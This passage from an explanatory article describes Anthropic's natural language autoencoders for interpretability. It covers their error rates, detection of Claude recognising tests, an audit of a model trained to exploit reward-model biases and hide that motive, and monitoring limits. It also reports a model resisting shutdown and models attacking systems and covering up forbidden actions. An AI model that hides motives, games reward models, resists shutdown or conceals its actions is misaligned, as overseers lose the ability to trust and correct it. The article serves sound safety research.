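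- The activation reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activations.

At first the verbaliser can't make sense of activations at all, so the researchers begin by training both modules on summaries that another Claude model wrote. After that, nobody tells the verbaliser what to write. It gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's guess, $\hat{h}$, is closer to the original activations, $h$. If $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the activations, the share of the variation that the two modules manage to recover is

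$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone give a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude had written anything, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit several times. Claude then ended the couplet with "rabbit". To test whether the text reflected a real plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its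 most common endings, although the intervention fully succeeded only about half the time.

The same text also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false text

A high score shows that the text carries information about the activations. It doesn't show that each statement in the text is true.

If a model reads only Korean history and recipes, the verbaliser could write that the text mentions King Jungjong whenever the activations come from Korean history, and that it mentions a lemon whenever they come from a recipe. The reconstructor could learn to tell the two kinds of text apart perfectly from these statements, and so get a perfect score for this distinction, even if every statement were false because none of the texts mentioned the king or a lemon.

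The real training has the same gap. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the verbaliser's text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction score kept rising. The researchers also checked whether the finished tool hides information in its choice of words. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning. This is evidence against a secret code, but it doesn't show that the text is true, because a false statement about King Jungjong is just as useful to the reconstructor when translated into French.

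Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the errors by having another model check statements about the text Claude was reading. They found false statements at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Meanwhile, reconstruction improved and the explanations became more informative on all five of the team's tests, though sometimes only slightly (on one test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%). Reconstruction is therefore a reasonable proxy for how much useful information an explanation contains, but a poor one for how many of its statements are true.

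Patterns in the errors can help readers judge which statements to trust. Statements about a general theme, such as Korean history, were true more often than statements about a named person or an exact quotation. Statements that recurred at several nearby words were also more likely to be true. Most false statements were still related to the subject. On average, deleting a true statement made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

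All these checks concern statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the input itself. People most want statements about what the model is planning or suspects, and there is nothing to compare those with. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could also infer something plausible that the activations don't contain, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

### Does the model think it's in a test?

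Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this problem for one important case, whether Claude represents its situation as a test. They couldn't observe what Claude believed, so they made changes that should make the belief stronger or weaker. They compared tests with real use, strengthened or weakened a steering vector for test recognition, and rewrote test questions to look more realistic. The texts mentioned testing more or less often, as the researchers had predicted, although several of the differences for rewritten questions could have been due to chance.

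Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs in the texts that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. Claude never mentioned such a suspicion in its own writing during the destructive-actions test.

These percentages depend on a somewhat arbitrary rule. The researchers sampled 50 words or fragments from each of Claude's responses and counted the response if the explanation of any of them mentioned a test. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, the method detected suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, so it must have missed some cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare one situation with another. This seems right, because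 if the tool makes similar errors in both situations, a large difference between the figures can be informative even when neither is accurate.

### An audit with a known answer

The team also tested the tool on a practical task, auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had earlier trained to have a hidden motive. The model had learned from invented documents that the systems used to score AI answers share 52 odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. The auditor was an AI agent, which succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting the biases.

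Nanda and colleagues admired an earlier version of this game but noted that the auditors' dataset included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate search for those documents. Real auditors may have no such documents to find, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the game without giving the auditors access to the training data.

In that version, auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found the phrase "known reward model biases" or something similar in the verbaliser's text. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that linked those habits.

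By the pragmatists' standard this is a good result, because the tool beat the alternatives on a task that resembles a real one. But when the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching worked well on its own and the new tool added nothing. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. Its success depended on which layer it read, and a version trained on a later layer of the same model never mentioned the scoring systems.

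Even the successful auditors failed at least 85% of the time. If separate attempts were independent, ten of them at 15% each would have about an 80% chance of including a win:

$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

But attempts that use the same tool on the same model may well miss the same things. In the game, a grader who knew the answer picked out the winning reports, whereas in a real audit somebody would have to work out which of the ten reports to believe.

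### When is a partly false explanation good enough?

How to judge an explanation depends on what happens if one of its statements is false. An explanation with errors can still be very useful as a lead if someone checks it before relying on it.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation where Claude replied in Russian, the verbaliser's texts had referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. The researchers guessed that Claude had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language, perhaps because someone had translated the questions in its training data into English but left the answers as they were. They searched the data and found examples of this. The evidence for the fault then came from the training data, so it hardly mattered how many other statements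 in the texts were false.

Let $p$ be the probability that a lead is right, $c$ the cost of checking it, and $v$ the value of finding the fault. If a check reliably exposes false leads, it is worth making when

$$p\,v > c$$

If searching the training data takes one day and finding the fault would save twenty, any lead with more than a 5% chance of being right is worth checking. An engineer who had to act on the same lead without checking it might reasonably want it to be at least 90% likely to be right. An explanation can therefore be reliable enough to guide a search even when it is far too unreliable to be accepted as a conclusion.

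Some statements are much harder to check. In another test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's texts suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer itself, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this. But the texts also mentioned deception. Because they did so only where Claude misreported the tool's result, the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That is a sensible reading, but the second method supported only the part about arithmetic. A few words in such a text would not be enough evidence for a company to decide whether to withdraw a model for deceiving its users.

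A partly false explanation is also a poor basis for reassurance. Imagine that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden motive, and that an audit would find the motive 15% of the time if it existed and would never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 0.086$$

A tool that could settle a safety question by finding something may be almost worthless as proof of safety, because finding nothing leaves the question nearly as open as before. Anthropic looks for themes in the texts rather than relying on single statements, and tries to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

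The amount of text the tool generates also limits its usefulness. It writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each token it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this makes it impractical to apply throughout a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor with a longer transcript has to choose which parts to examine, and could miss the important one.

### Nearer goals at Anthropic

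Lindsey says his team shifted to nearer-term work partly because reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This complicates the advice to try simple methods first. Researchers could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because the model had written down its confusion, but a later model might not write it down.

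Another reason is that models have misbehaved outside tests, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what such a model was responding to, and they can't wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors built on tools of this kind on models in use, but he doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

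The shift is evidence about what is urgent and achievable soon, but only weak evidence about whether Gao's programme would succeed given another ten years. Lindsey's team also still does basic research on how models represent their situation and how training in one setting changes their behaviour in others. The team may need that research to make its monitors more reliable, since more training improved the verbaliser's reconstructions without making its statements more truthful.
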